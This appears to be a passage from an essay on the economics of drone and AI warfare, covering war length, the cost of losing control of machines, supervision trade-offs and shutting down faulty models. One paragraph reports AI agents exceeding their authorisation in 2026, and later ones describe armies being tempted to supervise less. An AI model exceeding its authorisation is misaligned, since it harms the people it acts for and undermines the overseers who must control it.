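A major war would remove political and bureaucratic obstacles fastest, and these greatly hinder a large military in peacetime. A small polity under attack may already have overcome them, but it still has to get chips, motors and trained people. Ukraine's leaders initially resisted FPV and fibre-optic drones because they seemed too primitive, and changed their minds when the alternative was losing territory. A long war therefore tends to shrink the small side's advantage in adaptability and make industry more important.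 In a short war, the larger side may not have time to adapt, and Steckler mainly warns the United States that it could face such a war with China.

### When the owner can't rely on the machines

All the models also assume that whoever pays for force commands it. But soldiers can disobey, and software can fail to follow instructions. In 2026, AI developers disclosed cases of their agents exceeding their authorisation, and some developers paused part of their work while they improved their safeguards. These agents weren't weapons, but an army might use similar systems to plan operations or attack computer networks.

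A small risk of losing control of a machine can cost more than the machine itself. Suppose a drone costs $600, and on one mission in a thousand it does $1 million of damage to its own side or to civilians. The expected damage is $1,000 a mission, so the effective cost is $1,600. If the drone's price then falls tenfold to $60, the effective cost falls by only about a third, to $1,060. Halving the risk of an accident would save $500, almost as much as the price cut.

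The problem may get worse with scale if machines that go wrong can influence one another. Suppose each machine is worth $1,000 to its owner, and the expected damage, in dollars, is 0.01 times the square of the number of machines. The owner does best with 20,000 machines at a price of $600 each, and with 47,000 at $60. A tenfold price cut therefore little more than doubles the fleet, while the ratio contest predicted a fleet ten times as large.

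More supervision reduces the risk but raises a, the share of work that can't be automated. If a rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the gain from machines that are ten times cheaper falls from a factor of 5.3 to 2.7. A rival that accepts the risk keeps the larger gain, at least until something goes wrong, so each side has a reason to supervise less than it would like. Steckler fears a race to the bottom if armies hand over decisions carelessly.

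Commanders may also refuse to use a system they don't trust. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, a warship's captain delayed an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. An owner may have to switch off every copy of a faulty model at once. If the machines are off a tenth of the time, each available machine costs 11 per cent more on average, but a shutdown during an invasion could lose the war.

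It is unclear whether this limit is temporary. Testing and experience can make a particular system more reliable, but armies will want to replace it with more capable systems that may fail in new ways. The limit most constrains whoever depends on the newest systems at the largest scale, so it makes a single dominant actor less likely. It also weakens a ruler who hopes to govern with machines, because the people who supervise the machines can refuse to cooperate.

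A small polity that uses simple guidance software faces less risk, since a person still chooses each target. If it downloads a large open-weight model to plan its defence and the developer later finds a fault, nobody can force the polity to stop using the model, but it may not have the specialists to repair the fault.
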